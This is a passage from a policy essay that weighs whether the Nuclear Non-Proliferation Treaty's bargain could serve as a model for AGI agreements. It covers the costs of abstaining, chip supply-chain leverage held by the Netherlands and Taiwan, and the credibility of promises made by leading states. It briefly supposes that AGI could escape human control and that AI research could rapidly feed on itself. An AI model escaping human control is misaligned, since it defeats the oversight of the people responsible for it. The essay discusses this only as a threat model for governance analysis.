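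Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools. He would pair openness with hardware controls and an institution that does for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology. His warning fits India's experience after 1974, when exclusion encouraged it to develop its own nuclear industry outside inspection. His remedy depends on the same unproven chip features as the other proposals and would take years to reach the chips already in use.

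### What abstaining costs and what it buys

Giving up nuclear weapons had little effect on daily life in most countries. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the treaty lets every member use it. Horowitz and Kahn object that AI has uses in nearly every sector, so countries would give up far more under wide restrictions. Belfield replies that his agreement would cover very little hardware. He cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The estimate dates from 2024 or earlier, and even a small number of chips can matter a great deal to an economy that comes to depend on them.

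The benefit of abstaining also changes. Joseph Nye's argument that more nuclear powers mean more danger for everyone transfers fairly well to misuse of AGI. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, every additional government or company that holds it without good safeguards adds to the risk, so a small country gains when others abstain.

The treaty's bargain transfers badly to the danger that AGI escapes human control. The leading countries would be the most likely to cause that accident, because they would build the most powerful systems first. A rule that restrained Brazil and Indonesia while American and Chinese companies continued would leave most of the danger in place. A government mainly worried about loss of control would gain much more from a ban that binds every country equally than from a two-class treaty. Such a treaty would still help somewhat by reducing the number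 of competitors, since a leader with no close rival can be more careful, but the government would have to trust the leader to do so.

The treaty also lets states change their minds. A non-nuclear-weapon state can withdraw and, if it has the skills, build a weapon within a few years. China tested its first bomb nineteen years after the United States and still acquired a useful deterrent, because a state with a small arsenal can deter one with a much larger arsenal. If AI systems take over AI research, a lead could grow too fast for a late starter to catch up. Scher and colleagues think such a feedback loop might produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. A state that abstained and then regretted it might gain nothing by withdrawing.

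People who would copy the treaty and people who would not disagree mainly about this possibility. If progress stays gradual, Horowitz and Kahn are probably right that AI needs something more like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that everyone uses. If a lead can become permanent, the nuclear comparison understates the problem, since no nuclear power after 1949 could expect to dominate all the others. Hatz answers critics of the analogy in general by pointing out that it can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear methods would not work. This is a reason to study the treaty, but it is not a reason to copy it.

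### Whether the leaders could make believable promises

Few countries could credibly threaten to race to build AGI. Gomes cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's large AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries had public cloud regions with the chips used for AI. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, China may be close enough behind the United States that Washington would want a deal, but perhaps so close that Beijing would not accept one. Most other countries are so far behind that a leader gains little by offering them something in return for restraint. The superpowers of the 1960s, by contrast, had to bargain with several states that could have built a bomb.

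Some countries also have leverage through their role in the chip supply chain. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the chain's value, according to O'Keefe. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could demand a say in the rules in return for enforcing them. O'Keefe wants formal procedures that would check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". But a vote would help less than it seems to, because the six governments that gave way over India in 2008 did so even though they had vetoes.

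Governments without chips or factories would depend on promises, and the value of those promises would depend on the form of the benefit. Access to a model over the internet is easy to withdraw, as the American order of June 2026 showed. Weights and chips inside the recipient's territory are much harder to take back, so recipients would prefer them, but O'Keefe fears that a state could collect them and then leave the agreement. Either way, one side would have to trust the other. The nuclear suppliers faced a milder version of this problem because they could deliver a reactor and still control its fuel.

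A leader's promise is easier to believe when keeping it also serves the leader. Sharing safety research is the best example, since an accident in a laggard's laboratory could harm the leader too. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers an agreement that would commit the follower to the leader's safety research. But sharing that research can still reveal how a system works. Hatz cites Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China, which found that the more complex technologies required close technical contact and a lot of trust.

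A promise to share AGI, or the wealth it produces, would be much harder to believe. The nuclear-weapon states have neglected their promise to disarm even though they had reasons to care whether the others stayed in the treaty, and a leader with a permanent advantage in AGI might have no such reasons. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further proliferation. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If the same conditions apply to AGI, the United States and China would first have to conclude that neither could safely win the race to build it. Weaker states would then have to receive their benefits, in a form they could keep, before a leader no longer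 needed their consent.
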